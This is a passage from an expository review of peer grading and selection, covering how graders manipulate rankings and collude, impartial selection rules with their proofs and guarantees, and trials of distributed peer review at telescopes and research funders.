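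To see how people manipulate rankings, the researchers had 55 students in a graduate AI course play a game and told them to cheat. Each student took the role of one of 20 contestants, whose quality ranged from 1 to 20, and ranked four others whose quality they could see. The Borda count combined the rankings. In the first four rounds the other contestants were honest bots, and after each round the students learned whether their strategy would help on average. In the fifth round they played against each other.

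Suppose a student's own quality is 10 and the other four contestants have qualities of 16, 12, 7 and 2. The honest ranking is 16, 12, 7, 2. The student can manipulate the result effectively by ranking the most distant contestants first, which gives 2, 16, 7, 12. Most of the points then go to contestants well ahead or well behind, and the fewest go to the closest rival. In the first round, half the students whose strategy the researchers could classify reversed the honest order instead. Reversing helps contestants near the top, but those near the bottom give the most points to their closest rivals, so on average it is no better than ranking honestly.

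The table shows how many of the classified students used each strategy and how often the test detected manipulation in random samples of 20 players. In one version of the test, the organiser also has honest rankings of the same works for reference.

| Round | Reversed the order | Put distant contestants first | Detected with honest rankings | Detected without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 61% | 17% |
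| 2 | 33% | 53% | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 5% | 93% | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 3% | 96% | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 6% | 78% | 9% | 8% |

The test detects only manipulation that succeeds. A ranking designed to beat honest opponents often fails when everyone else is manipulating too, so without a reference the test found little manipulation. The reference lets the organiser calculate whether each ranking would have helped its author if everyone else had been honest. The low figure for the fifth round seems to be due to bad luck in who ranked whom, since the test with a reference also detected that round's strategies in simulations with 1,000 random assignments.

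An organiser without an answer key usually has no honest rankings to use as a reference. An instructor could rank one assignment herself to check a course for manipulation, and her ranking wouldn't have to be perfect. In simulations, the test still worked when the reference reversed the order of two works three places apart about a quarter of the time. Without a reference, she could combine the results from several years of the course. In either case, the test shows only that some people in the group manipulated their rankings. This protects individuals from false accusations, but the organiser can't tell whose rankings to discard.

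Olckers and Walsh suggest that the difficulty of cheating well might keep people honest. The students in the game needed feedback and a hint to find a good strategy, even though they knew exactly how good their own entry was. Real graders seldom know their own standing or the effect of their reports. But manipulation that doesn't help the grader can still put the wrong people at the top.

### Collusion

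Graders can also cooperate. Most simply, two people give each other good reviews. In a ring of three, A praises B, B praises C and C praises A. The test for rankings would normally miss this, because each grader's report helps somebody else's work.

At computer science conferences, colluders must first arrange to review each other's papers. Many conferences let reviewers *bid*, or state which papers they would like to review, and many reviewers are also authors. Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, tested whether organisers could find collusion rings from bids and lists of authors alone. They used part of the real bids from a 2021 conference, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers, and a larger set of artificial bids. Because there are no reliable records of how real colluders bid, the researchers picked random groups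 of authors and added bids by group members on each other's papers. They then simulated how papers would be assigned, using a formula in which a bid doubles a reviewer's match score for a paper.

Honest reviewers can look like a collusion ring because people in a narrow specialty often want to read one another's papers. The researchers counted a link whenever one member of a group had bid on another's paper, then measured what share of the group's possible links existed. In both datasets, many honest groups had as high a share as a plausible ring would, so no method that uses only this measure could tell those groups from rings.

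The algorithms also missed rings that were denser than any honest group of the same size. An organiser doesn't know how large a ring is, so an algorithm must compare small, dense groups with larger, looser ones, and it often picks the wrong group. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best algorithm's output had an average overlap of only 31 percent with the true ring, measured as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. If an algorithm flagged ten people with that overlap, about five would be innocent. Larger rings with many links were easier to find.

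Colluders could gain a lot without being caught. In the data from the real conference, undetected rings got a member assigned to as many as 30 percent of their papers, and up to 54 percent of the members had at least one paper reviewed by another member. For the artificial bids, the figures were 24 and 35 percent. Jecmen and colleagues conclude that detection needs other information, such as how closely a paper matches a reviewer's own research. This would expose colluders who bid on papers far outside their field, but might miss those who collude with close colleagues.

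Organisers can instead make collusion harder without identifying anyone. In 2021 AAAI, a large AI conference, did not allow two people to review each other's papers, and it also limited which countries a paper's reviewers could come from. The rule against mutual reviewing stops two people from trading reviews, but not three people who review each other in a circle. Organisers can also assign papers partly at random, so no reviewer can be sure of getting a particular paper. If they cap the probability at 50 percent, a ring member who wants to review a friend's paper will fail at least half the time. However, some papers will go to less suitable reviewers, because the organisers also give less weight to honest bids.

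Punishing suspected colluders requires stronger evidence. ICML 2026 rejected papers by reviewers who had broken its ban on language models, and its evidence was that their reviews contained phrases planted by the conference's hidden instructions. A suspicious pattern of bids is much weaker evidence, and a false accusation could damage an honest researcher's reputation. An organiser could respond to such a pattern by keeping the people involved from reviewing each other's papers, which would do very little harm if they were innocent, and investigate further before doing anything more serious.

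### When peers are still the best judges

A biased judgement can still contain useful information. Before mentioning any stakes, Hussam and colleagues had asked the owners in Amravati to predict who would gain the most from a grant. They then gave grants to a random third of the owners. On average, a grant raised monthly household income by 9.5 percent of the grant's value and monthly profits by 11.4 percent. For owners their neighbours had ranked in the top third, the gains were 30 and 24 percent. Giving the money to that third instead of a random third would have roughly tripled the total return.

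The alternative is to choose people using facts an outsider can collect, such as age, education and business size. The next table shows the estimated monthly return for the top third under each method.

| Method of choosing the top third | Return measured by household income | Return measured by profits |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about owner and business | 14% | 29% |
| Neighbours' rankings | 30% | 24% |
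| Both together | 38% | 35% |

The neighbours did better on income and slightly worse on profits. Combining the two sources did best on both. Masetto and Ubfal, in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the study's main findings and found one minor coding error.

These predictions would probably have been less honest if they had decided who got the money. If stakes had weakened them by the same 30 percent as the other rankings, the top third might have returned roughly 20 to 24 percent, still about twice the average. This is a rough extrapolation.

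Olckers and Walsh draw a similar conclusion from studies of aid programmes in Indonesia and Malawi. In Malawi, village chiefs were more likely to give food subsidies to their relatives. Local selection can still be the best option, because an outside committee reading applications may cost more and choose less well.

But local knowledge varies. When researchers asked 507 residents of Abidjan, in Côte d'Ivoire, to rank their neighbours from poorest to richest, many of the rankings were circular, putting A below B, B below C and C below A. The rankings also correlated only weakly with other measures of wealth. The owners in Amravati knew each other much better. On average, they reported visiting another member of their group 22 times in the previous month.

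## Selection rules under which no grade affects the grader's own chance

In the earlier example of three colleagues and one award, C could win outright by not nominating B. Under an impartial rule, no participant can change their own probability of selection by changing their reports while everyone else's stay the same. The rule may use C's nomination to choose between A and B, but not to decide whether C wins.

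Barring people from grading themselves doesn't stop their grades from affecting their own chances. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) describes a system in which language models rate one another's answers and the organiser ignores self-ratings. A model's ratings of its competitors can still change its own rank.

### One nomination each and one prize

Holzman and Moulin studied rules that always award a single prize, without using chance, when each person nominates exactly one other. Olckers and Walsh report Holzman and Moulin's theorem that no such rule can be impartial and also meet two modest requirements: a person whom everyone else nominates always wins, and a person whom nobody nominates never wins.

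With three people, even the first property is impossible. Suppose A nominates B, B nominates C, and C nominates A. Somebody has to win, say A. If A nominates C instead, A must still win, because the rule is impartial. But both others now nominate C, so C must win too. The same argument works if B or C wins under the original nominations.

With four or more people, a rule can have either property alone. If A's nominee always wins, the winner always has a nomination, but A can never win. Another rule ignores D's nomination and makes D the winner by default, but anyone else wins instead if all the others except D nominate them. Unanimous favourites then always win, but D may win with no nominations.

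To see why four people can't have both properties, suppose a rule did, and shuffle everyone's names at random before applying it. This produces a lottery that treats people alike, is still impartial and still has both properties. Now let A nominate B, let B nominate C, and let C and D both nominate A. Each person's chance of winning follows from what would happen if they changed their own nomination:

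- D has no nominations, so D's chance is 0.
- If B nominated A instead, A would have every possible nomination and would certainly win. B's chance would be 0, so it is 0 now.
- If A nominated C instead, A and C would have two nominations each and be in identical positions. A's chance would be 1/2, so it is 1/2 now.
- If C nominated B instead, D's chance would be 0. B's would be 1/2, because B could switch to A and create the same kind of tie. A's would be 1/4, because A could switch to D and create two pairs who nominate each other. That leaves 1/4 for C, so C's chance is 1/4 now.

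These chances add up to only 3/4, although somebody always has to win. No such rule can therefore exist.

The conflict disappears if the number of prizes can vary. An organiser can give the prize to anyone whom more than half the participants nominate, and otherwise keep it. The organiser can also award extra prizes. Under a rule by Tamura and Ohseto, everyone with the most nominations wins, and so does any runner-up who is one nomination behind a sole leader and nominated that leader. Such a runner-up might have tied for the lead by nominating somebody else, and the extra prize removes her reason to do so. The drawback is that if five people nominate each other in a circle, all five win.

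The organiser can also draw one nomination at random, and the person it names wins. The nomination a person makes doesn't affect their own chance of winning, and the winner always has at least one nomination. But a person whom everyone else nominates will lose if the organiser draws the nomination that person made.

### How close an impartial rule can come to the most popular choice

From here on, participants may nominate as many people as they like, or nobody. Alon and colleagues judge a rule by comparing the average number of nominations its winner has with the most that anyone received. For example, a rule guarantees 1/2 if, for every pattern of nominations, its winner has on average at least half as many as the most-nominated person.

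An impartial rule that picks a single winner without randomness cannot guarantee that the winner has any nominations, even when another candidate does. Suppose A and B are the only candidates, they nominate each other, and A wins. If B withdraws the nomination of A, B must still lose, because B's own nominations cannot affect whether B wins. A then wins with no nominations, although B has one.

Choosing more winners doesn't help if their number is fixed. Suppose the rule picks two people out of three, and leaves out C when there are no nominations. Now let A and B each either nominate C or abstain, while C abstains. In three of these four cases, C is the only person with a nomination, so the rule has to pick C to guarantee that the winners have any nominations. A's own choice can't affect whether A wins, so A wins in an even number of the four cases, and so does B. Since C wins in exactly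 three, the total number of wins must be odd, but two winners in each of four cases make eight. Alon and colleagues use this argument to rule out a guarantee for any fixed number of winners smaller than the whole group.

*Partitioning* people into judges and candidates prevents their nominations from affecting their own chances. To select a single winner, the organiser tosses a coin for each person to assign them to one of the two groups. The candidate with the most nominations from judges wins. The rule is impartial because judges can't win and candidates' nominations don't count.

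This rule guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least 1/4 as many nominations as the most popular person. The most popular person is a candidate half the time, and on average half of her nominators are then judges. When she is a candidate, the winner has at least as many nominations from judges as she does, so the winner's average is at least 1/2 × 1/2 of her total. The rule does no better than 1/4 in a large group with only one nomination, because that nomination counts only if the nominator is a judge and the nominee is a candidate.

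*Optimal Impartial Selection* (Fischer and Klimm, 2013) shows that the same rule does better when the most popular person has more nominations. It guarantees 3/8 if she has two and 0.44 if she has ten. It can't guarantee more than 1/2, because she is a judge half the time.

Their own *permutation rule* considers people one at a time, so that far more nominations count:

1. The organiser puts everyone in random order. The first person is the provisional winner.
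2. She takes the next person and counts the nominations from people earlier in the order, leaving out any from the provisional winner.
3. If the newcomer has at least as many as the provisional winner had from people earlier in the order, the newcomer takes over. Otherwise the newcomer is out.
4. She continues to the end of the order, and the last provisional winner gets the prize.

Suppose the order is A, B, C, D. A nominates B and D, B nominates C and D, and C nominates D. Neither A nor B has a nomination that counts yet, so B takes over from A. A is now out, so A's nomination of B counts, giving B one. C's only nomination comes from B, the provisional winner, so it doesn't count and C is out. D has two that count, from A and C, and wins. The rule is impartial because a person's nominations count only once that person can no longer win.

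The permutation rule guarantees 1/2. If A's nomination of B is the only one, B wins whenever A comes earlier in the order, which happens half the time. Fischer and Klimm proved the general result by splitting people into more and more groups. With g groups taken in turn, the guarantee is (g − 1)/(2g), which is 0.25 for two groups and 0.45 for ten, and approaches 1/2 as g grows.

If people may abstain, no impartial rule can guarantee that the winner has, on average, more than half the highest number of nominations. Suppose A and B nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone. Their chances of winning add up to at most 1, so one of them, say A, wins with probability at most 1/2. If A withdraws the nomination of B, A's chance stays the same because the rule is impartial. A now has the only nomination, so the highest number is one, but the winner has at most half a nomination on average.

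### Better guarantees

This argument needs people who abstain. If everyone must nominate somebody, the guarantees improve:

| Nominations per person | Guarantee of the permutation rule | Ceiling for any impartial rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, including none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| At least one | Between 7/12 and 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Exactly one | 2/3 | 0.724 |

For the case where each participant makes exactly one nomination, *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (2023) combines the permutation rule with another to reach a guarantee of 0.669, and proves the ceiling of 0.724. According to *A Near-Optimal Mechanism for Impartial Selection* (2014), the permutation rule's guarantee approaches 3/4 as the favourite's nominations increase. Olckers and Walsh describe a more elaborate rule from that 2014 paper that gets close to 1 when the favourite has many nominations. It first uses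 a sample of participants to decide how to divide the rest.

Letting the number of prizes vary also raises the known guarantee, from 7/12 with exactly two winners to 2/3 if the organiser may sometimes choose only one. She can run the permutation rule forwards and then backwards through the order, and give a single prize if the same person wins both times.

In *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025) let the organiser start with a prediction of who will be most popular, perhaps from an expert or a language model that isn't taking part. She can't tell in advance whether the prediction is right. With one winner and any number of nominations, she can raise the guarantee for a correct prediction to 0.8, but the guarantee for a wrong one then falls to 0.2, because the two can't add up to more than 1.

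The trade-off is better when each person makes exactly one nomination. The organiser puts the predicted favourite last in the order, after all her possible nominators. The guarantee is 1 if the prediction is right and 1/2 if it is wrong, compared with 2/3 without a prediction. If up to two people can win, the organiser can put the two predicted favourites at opposite ends of the order. The guarantee is again 1 if the prediction is right. If it is wrong, the guarantee is 1/2, the same as the rule achieves without randomness or a prediction.

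### Choosing several winners from grades

Conferences and employers often need to choose several winners from grades or rankings. Aziz, Lev and colleagues show in *Strategyproof Peer Selection* that repeating an impartial rule for one winner, removing each winner before the next round, isn't impartial. A participant can gain by supporting a very strong rival, because the rival then wins early and leaves the contest.

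Alon and colleagues' partition rule works for several winners. The organiser splits people into groups and picks a fixed number from each, counting only reports from outside the group. Its guarantee approaches 1 as the number of winners grows. But if one group contains most of the best people, some of them will lose to weaker people in other groups.

Aziz and colleagues propose *Dollar Partition*, a rule in which the number of winners from each group depends on the grades. Each participant divides one point among people outside their own group. Each group gets places in proportion to the points its members receive, and the members with the most points fill those places.

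In their example, 18 people are in three groups of six, and six will win. Everyone agrees that the six best are numbers 1 to 4, in the first group, and 7 and 8, in the second. The first group's members give their six points to the second group, and the other 12 people give theirs to the first.

| Group | Points | Places under Dollar Partition | Winners under Dollar Partition | Winners with two places per group |
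|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 12 | 12/18 × 6 = 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 |
| 7–12 | 6 | 6/18 × 6 = 2 | 7, 8 | 7, 8 |
| 13–18 | 0 | 0 | None | 13, 14 |

Under Dollar Partition, everyone must give a total of exactly one point to people outside their own group, so nobody can change the number of places their own group gets. When the groups' shares of places aren't whole numbers, the rule rounds them up, so with five groups there can be up to four extra winners. A later version uses a lottery to select exactly the intended number.

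Aziz and colleagues simulated 130 people in five groups, with about 25 winners. Graders made small random errors and each judged 10 or 15 others. In the worst of 1,000 runs, Dollar Partition selected 20 of the best 26 people, while fixed places per group selected 17. With five or fewer grades per person, fixed places did slightly better on average. Picking the highest scorers beat every impartial rule. But the simulated graders were all honest, so the test measured the accuracy lost to impartiality without showing whether impartial rules do better when graders are dishonest.

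*PeerNomination* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) avoids groups by letting the number of winners vary. Suppose 30 of 120 people, or a quarter, should win and each person ranks nine others. Each grader then nominates the top quarter of their list, which is 2.25 people. They nominate the top two for certain and the third with probability 0.25. Anyone nominated by at least five of their nine graders wins. The rule is impartial because one person's success doesn't reduce anyone else's chance.

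The number of winners is close to the target on average if graders are accurate, but it can vary a lot. In a group of three with one intended winner, suppose each person is ranked first by one of the other two. Each then wins with probability 2/3, independently of the others, so all three win 30 percent of the time and nobody wins 4 percent of the time. The organiser can bring the average closer to the target by adjusting the number of nominations per grader, but she must do this before she sees the rankings. Otherwise, graders could rank people in ways that made her loosen the standard.

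In simulations with 120 people, PeerNomination found more of the true winners than the exact version of Dollar Partition, except when each person graded only five others and so had little more than one nomination to give. With nine grades per person, PeerNomination was nearly as accurate as an ordinary Borda count, which isn't impartial. It usually selected less than one extra person on average, and it kept its overall advantage over Dollar Partition when both had to select the same number.

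Partitioning can also prevent the best judge of an essay from grading it, because that judge may be in the same group as the author. If groups are random, this happens about half the time with two groups and a tenth of the time with ten. Olckers and Walsh describe work by Dhull and colleagues on assigning graders to make the most of their expertise despite this restriction. Using more groups keeps more experts available, but Mattei and colleagues found that the accuracy of partition rules fell by 3 to 4 percent as they increased the number of groups from two to ten.

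### Ranking everyone

An employer may want a full ranking of job applicants, not just a set of winners. An impartial ranking rule must ensure that nobody can change the probability of ending up in any given position. Kahng, Kotturi and colleagues, in *Ranking Wily People Who Rank Each Other*, study three such rules:

- *Naive-Bipartite* splits people into two halves at random. Each half ranks the other, and the organiser alternates between the two lists.
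- *Committee* picks a few people at random to rank everyone else. The other committee members decide each member's position, and each member has reserved positions so that they can't displace one another. With four members, the first can take position 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second 2, 6, 10 and so on.
- *k-Partite* splits people into k groups, each of which ranks everybody. A person usually gets the position that one of the other groups chose, but occasionally gets a more or less random one. With four groups, the first outcome has a probability of at least 2/3.

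No impartial rule can reliably put everyone near their position under the Borda count. Kahng and colleagues construct a case in which everybody would tie on points if not for one person's ranking, which decides whether that same person comes first or last. An impartial rule can't use that ranking to place the person, so it puts them far from their Borda position at least half the time. For Committee and k-Partite, they instead prove that people in large groups usually end up at or near a position that the original method would give them if the rankings were slightly different.

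Kotturi, Kahng and colleagues tested these rules with real workers in *HirePeer*. Their first study examined whether workers respond to being told that a rule is impartial. On Mechanical Turk, 170 workers corrected a product review, then ranked it among others. The corrected review's true rank was sixth, but workers would earn a bonus if it finished in the top five.

| What workers read about the rule | Average position they gave their own review |
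|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.3 |
| It prevents you from cheating | 4.4 |
| It protects you from other workers' cheating | 5.0 |
| Your ranking will not affect your own item's position | 5.5 |

Only the last message made a statistically significant difference. Workers became more honest when they heard that lying wouldn't help them, though they still ranked themselves a little too high.

In the second study, two groups of 50 workers wrote advice for newcomers to the site and then compared pairs of other people's advice. The writers of the ten best pieces in each group would receive bonuses of up to $10. The researchers told only one group that their comparisons wouldn't affect their own place in the ranking. Outside workers with no stake in the result judged 50 pairs from each group, and the researchers measured how well each group's ranking agreed with these judgments.

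| Group and ranking rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message, ordinary rule | 96.6% |
| Message, Naive-Bipartite | 88.8% |
| Message, Committee | 80.4% |
| Message, k-Partite | 78.3% |

The simplest impartial rule was the most accurate of the three, even though it has the weakest theoretical guarantee. It ignores about three quarters of all comparisons, because a comparison counts only if both pieces come from the half that the grader isn't in. But lost information may not explain the whole gap. Workers who read the message were more likely to believe that their effort wouldn't affect their own position, and Kotturi and colleagues suspect that these workers compared the advice less carefully. The two groups' comparisons went through different rules, so the study can't separate the effect of lost information from the effect of less careful comparison.

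The ordinary rule was very accurate even though workers had a reason to cheat. The ways to cheat are less obvious when workers compare two other people's work than when they rank their own, so there may have been little dishonesty for an impartial rule to prevent. An employer in that position would lose accuracy by using an impartial rule.

The third study was a trial on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Eleven people applied to design a banner advertisement, and five completed the peer assessment. All five strongly agreed that the feedback helped them, but the six who dropped out might have disagreed.

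### Carelessness and favours

Impartiality gives graders no reason to read carefully, so Fischer and Klimm suggest adding peer-prediction payments, such as those that subtract the agreement expected by chance. The payment has to be money or something else separate from the prize, because if careful graders got a better chance of selection, their reports would affect their own chance again.

Impartial rules don't stop people from trading favours. Under a partition rule, two friends can help each other only if they are in different groups. If the organiser assigns people to five groups at random, this will happen about 80 percent of the time. She can put known friends in the same group, but she won't know about every friendship.

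Alon and colleagues prove that a rule that prevents such deals can't also choose well. If no set of participants can all gain by misreporting together, a rule that selects k people out of n can't guarantee more than k / (n − 1) of the nominations that the best k received. For five winners out of 100, that is 5.05 percent, while picking five people at random guarantees 5 percent.

People may also help friends without expecting anything in return, as the business owners in Amravati did. *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies* (Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński, 2025) studies a single grant that should go to someone in need, when everyone except the organiser knows who is needy. Participants most want the grant for themselves, then for a friend, and least for an enemy. Honesty is a dominant strategy only if people can't use their reports to help their friends or harm their enemies.

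If the organiser knows the relationships, she can judge each person using only reports from people who are neither that person's friends nor enemies. This always finds someone needy if every two participants have at least one such neutral person in common. Reports from enemies can also be useful under stricter conditions, where a lie would only move the grant from one enemy to another.

If she doesn't know the relationships, no rule can make honesty a dominant strategy and always choose someone needy when there is one. Bloch and colleagues compare two rules that do better than choosing a recipient at random. One lets a randomly chosen participant decide, and the other limits the choice to two people. The first is at least as good if everyone has two or more friends. Otherwise, under plausible conditions, the second does better in the worst case.

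Honest graders can also share a preference that the organiser doesn't want. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) points out that peer review may favour safe work over riskier ideas even when the selection rule is impartial.

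## Peer selection in telescope time and research grants

Astronomers typically ask for five to ten times as many nights on a leading telescope as it has, and a small committee usually chooses among their proposals. Michael Merrifield sat on such a committee for the European Southern Observatory (ESO) and had three weeks to assess 113 applications. He and Donald Saari, a specialist in voting theory, suggested that the applicants do the work instead. The method that Merrifield and Saari (2009) proposed in *Telescope time without tears* is now called *distributed peer review*:

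1. Each applicant receives a handful of other applicants' proposals.
2. She ranks them in the order she expects the whole community to prefer, whatever her own preferences. If she misses the deadline, the organiser rejects her own proposal.
3. The organiser combines all the rankings with a Borda count.
4. The organiser compares each applicant's ranking with the order of the same proposals in the combined list. If the two are close, the applicant's own proposal moves up a few places.

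Nobody's workload grows when more people apply, and anyone who submits several proposals has to review more.

Merrifield and Saari simulated 100 applicants who could not tell apart proposals within ten places of each other in true merit. When each applicant ranked eight proposals, the errors in the combined list were about as large as that uncertainty. The comparison in step 4 also distinguished competent reviewers fairly well from those who ranked at random or deliberately reversed the order. But all the competent reviewers perceived the same underlying merit, so the simulation did not include a reviewer who is right when most others are wrong.

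### A bonus for predicting the consensus

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried the scheme in 2013 with proposals for research on sensors. According to NSF's *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, each applicant reviewed seven proposals from a group of 25 to 40, and the bonus was worth at most two places. To calculate the bonus, the organiser adds up how far each of the seven proposals in the applicant's ranking is from its place in the combined order. The total is 0 for a perfect match and 24 for a complete reversal, and the bonus is roughly 2 × (24 − total) / 24 places.

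Suppose an applicant reads six conventional proposals, A to F, and a risky one, R. She thinks R is the best but correctly expects the group to rank it fifth.

| Ranking she submits | Total distance | Bonus in places |
|---|---|---|
| Her own opinion: R, A, B, C, D, E, F | 8 | 1.33 |
| Her forecast of the group: A, B, C, D, R, E, F | 0 | 2 |
| The forecast reversed: F, E, R, D, C, B, A | 24 | 0 |

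She gains two thirds of a place by hiding her opinion. The instructions ask for a forecast, so this isn't cheating. But suppose all seven people who read R privately think it is the best in their batch, and each expects the others to rank it fifth. They all rank it fifth, so R gets a third of the maximum Borda score instead of all of it, and everyone has predicted R's position correctly. Like other rewards for agreement, the bonus can reward a consensus that nobody believes in. Merrifield and Saari worried that it would lead to "conservative mediocrity", and suggested telling all applicants to favour exciting, speculative proposals.

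Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, simulated NSF's rules for 25 proposals, with funding for about the top 15 percent. Without the bonus, an applicant just below the cut-off could raise her chance of funding by up to 30 percentage points by reversing her ranking of the proposals she reviewed. With the bonus, reversal lowered her chance by about 8 points. They tested only complete reversal, and an applicant who distorted her ranking more subtly might keep part of the bonus.

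The bonus did not deter favours between friends. When the applicant with the 8th-best proposal reviewed a friend's proposal, which was 6th-best, he could rank it first and reverse the order of the rest. This raised the friend's chance of selection by nearly 30 points and lowered his own by about 0.3 points.

Naghizadeh and Liu also found that controversy hurt strong proposals and helped weaker ones, even when reviewers reviewed honestly. A strong proposal already ranks near the top of most batches, so enthusiastic reviewers can't raise it much, but hostile ones can lower it a lot. A weaker proposal has more room to rise than to fall. Reviewers of controversial work also lose part of their bonus because they disagree with each other.

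The pilot drew 131 proposals. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, by Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020), notes that NSF published no report on it, so there are no figures on how the rankings compared with a panel's. The pilot saved staff time and money, and the reviews seemed about as good as usual, according to a summary titled *A radical change in peer review*.

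### Gemini and ESO

The Gemini Observatory wanted to accept proposals every month, which was too often for a committee to meet. Mason, Côté and colleagues (2014) describe in *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* a trial with nine Canadian proposals, which eight of the applicants reviewed. Nine proposals are too few to establish much, but these reviewers and the regular panel ranked the same three proposals lowest. The reviewers' top two came third and fourth in the panel's ranking.

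Gemini averaged the scores, without a bonus. Some astronomers had suggested penalising reviewers whose scores differed most from the others', but six of the seven participants who gave feedback opposed this because they thought it would be unfair to first-time reviewers and people with genuine differences of opinion. When the programme began in 2015, it allocated up to a tenth of the time on one telescope.

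ESO ran a larger experiment in 2018, modelled on Gemini's programme. Volunteers submitted 172 proposals, and 167 of the volunteers completed their reviews of up to eight proposals each. ESO's usual panels assessed the same proposals, and Kerzendorf and colleagues compared the results by measuring how much of one ranking's top quarter was also in another's.

| Rankings compared | Overlap of top quarters |
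|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 25% |
| Two individual applicants | 34% |
| Two individual panel members | 33% |
| Two groups of three applicants | 41% |
| Two groups of three panel members | 45% |
| All the applicants and the panel before its meeting | 37% |
| All the applicants and the panel after its meeting | 26% |

Panel members thus agreed with each other only slightly more than applicants did. The last row is less favorable to distributed review, but the evidence is weak. It covers only 136 proposals, so chance can easily move the figure by ten points, and it leaves out 36 that the panel had already rejected, on which agreement might have been easier. The meeting also changed the panel's own opinion, since only 56 percent of the proposals in its top quarter beforehand stayed there.

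None of these figures measures accuracy, because a panel's verdict isn't ground truth. A panel's discussion may have corrected mistakes, or a persuasive member may have introduced some. Even if applicants and panels had agreed perfectly, they could have shared a prejudice against unusual ideas. Merrifield and Saari doubted that there is an objective way to rank a study of quasars against one of distant planets.

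The experiment also had no effect on who got telescope time, so applicants had nothing to gain by marking down a rival. Of the 147 participants who answered, 105 supported using the method for a future fast-track programme and 23 had concerns. But 91 said they had struggled to judge proposals outside their expertise, or might have judged them unfairly.

In 2022 ESO adopted distributed review for proposals that request less than 16 hours. These make up about half of all proposals but only a fifth of the observing time, so panels still allocate most of it. In the first round, 379 reviewers assessed 435 proposals, and each proposal received ten grades. *The First Results of Distributed Peer Review at ESO Show Promising Outcomes* (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues, 2023) reports that the grades had the same statistical pattern as those of panel members before discussion. Rejected applicants found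 other applicants' comments more useful than the panels', although only about 30 percent of applicants answered the survey. Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues (2025) report that ratings of panel comments had also improved by 2025, perhaps because panels had half as many proposals to read. ESO plans to extend the method to a larger share of proposals but will keep panels for cases such as very long requests.

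### ALMA

ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, began using distributed peer review for most of its proposals in 2021. *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues, 2022) counts 1,497 proposals and more than 1,000 reviewers in that round, and reports that applicants rated 73 percent of the comments as helpful. Since 2022, ALMA has used the method for all proposals in its main call except those for the largest programmes, which are about 2 percent of submissions.

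The change spread the reviewing among more people without reducing the total. In 2018, 146 panel members wrote 14,107 reviews, about 97 each. In 2025, 1,106 reviewers wrote 15,931 reviews of 1,595 proposals, about 14 each. ALMA saved the cost of bringing panels together, but applicants now have to review every time they apply.

In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*, Carpenter and Corvillón (2026) compared eight rounds of panel review with five rounds of distributed review. When two applicants had read the same two proposals, they ranked them in the same order 56 to 57 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Panel members agreed about as often before their discussions, and 63 to 71 percent of the time afterwards. About a quarter of proposals under distributed review came first in one reviewer's batch of ten and last in another's.

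Because agreement is so weak, it is important to have many reviewers. If opinions follow bell curves, agreement of 56.5 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between two reviewers. The average opinions of two separate groups of ten would have a correlation of about 0.72 if reviewers err independently. Discussion makes panel members agree more, but it also means their opinions are no longer independent. Carpenter and Corvillón cite studies in which separate panels reached quite different decisions on the same proposals.

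The rankings under the two systems followed similar patterns across regions, topics and types of observation. But no proposal went through both systems, and ALMA began concealing applicants' identities from reviewers when it switched systems, so the comparison can't show whether panels would have chosen the same projects.

### Incentives without a bonus

| Programme | Proposals | Reviewers | Proposals per reviewer | Bonus for matching the consensus |
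|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2013 | 131 | At most 131 | 7 | Up to two places |
| Gemini trial, 2014 | 9 | 8 | Up to 8 | None |
| ESO experiment, 2018 | 172 | 167 | Up to 8 | None |
| ESO, 2022 | 435 | 379 | 10 per proposal submitted | None |
| ALMA, 2025 | 1,595 | 1,106 | 10 per proposal submitted | None |

The observatories kept one of Merrifield and Saari's incentives, the rule that applicants who don't review have their own proposals disqualified. This makes people finish their reviews but not necessarily write good ones. In 2025 ALMA asked reviewers to rate other people's comments without seeing the accompanying ranks. They rated 54 percent as high quality, 36 percent as adequate and 10 percent as low quality. At that rate, an applicant who receives ten reviews has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one low-quality review. Carpenter and Corvillón suggest that compulsory reviewing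 may contribute to low-quality reviews, since some reviewers would otherwise have declined.

Kerzendorf and colleagues suggest rewarding reviewers whose comments applicants find helpful. Unlike the consensus bonus, this wouldn't penalise unusual opinions, but it could penalise harsh ones. In earlier surveys at ALMA, applicants rated comments higher when they came with a favourable rank.

A larger pool also reduces the temptation to cheat. In an NSF group of 25, an applicant reviews 7 of the 24 competing proposals, or 29 percent. An ALMA reviewer with ten proposals sees less than 1 percent of the total, or about 3 percent if only proposals in her own broad field compete with hers. Marking down a strong proposal is therefore much less likely to help her.

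Organisers can also separate reviewers from direct rivals, as partition rules do. In its experiment, ESO gave 60 of the volunteers no proposals for the telescope they had applied to use themselves. ESO ranks proposals separately for each telescope, so these reviewers couldn't have improved their own chances even if the results had counted. But the people who best understand a proposal are often applying for time on the same telescope. The system that ESO adopted matches reviewers to proposals by expertise and excludes conflicts such as shared teams or institutes.

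### Trials by research funders

The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, put 140 proposals through both distributed review and its usual process, in which staff draw up a shortlist and a panel of eight decides. In the distributed review, 323 applicants each read four or five proposals. The foundation ranked the proposals by a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme scores and so limits the damage one hostile reviewer can do. A proposal could win under either process, and the two sets of winners only partly overlapped.

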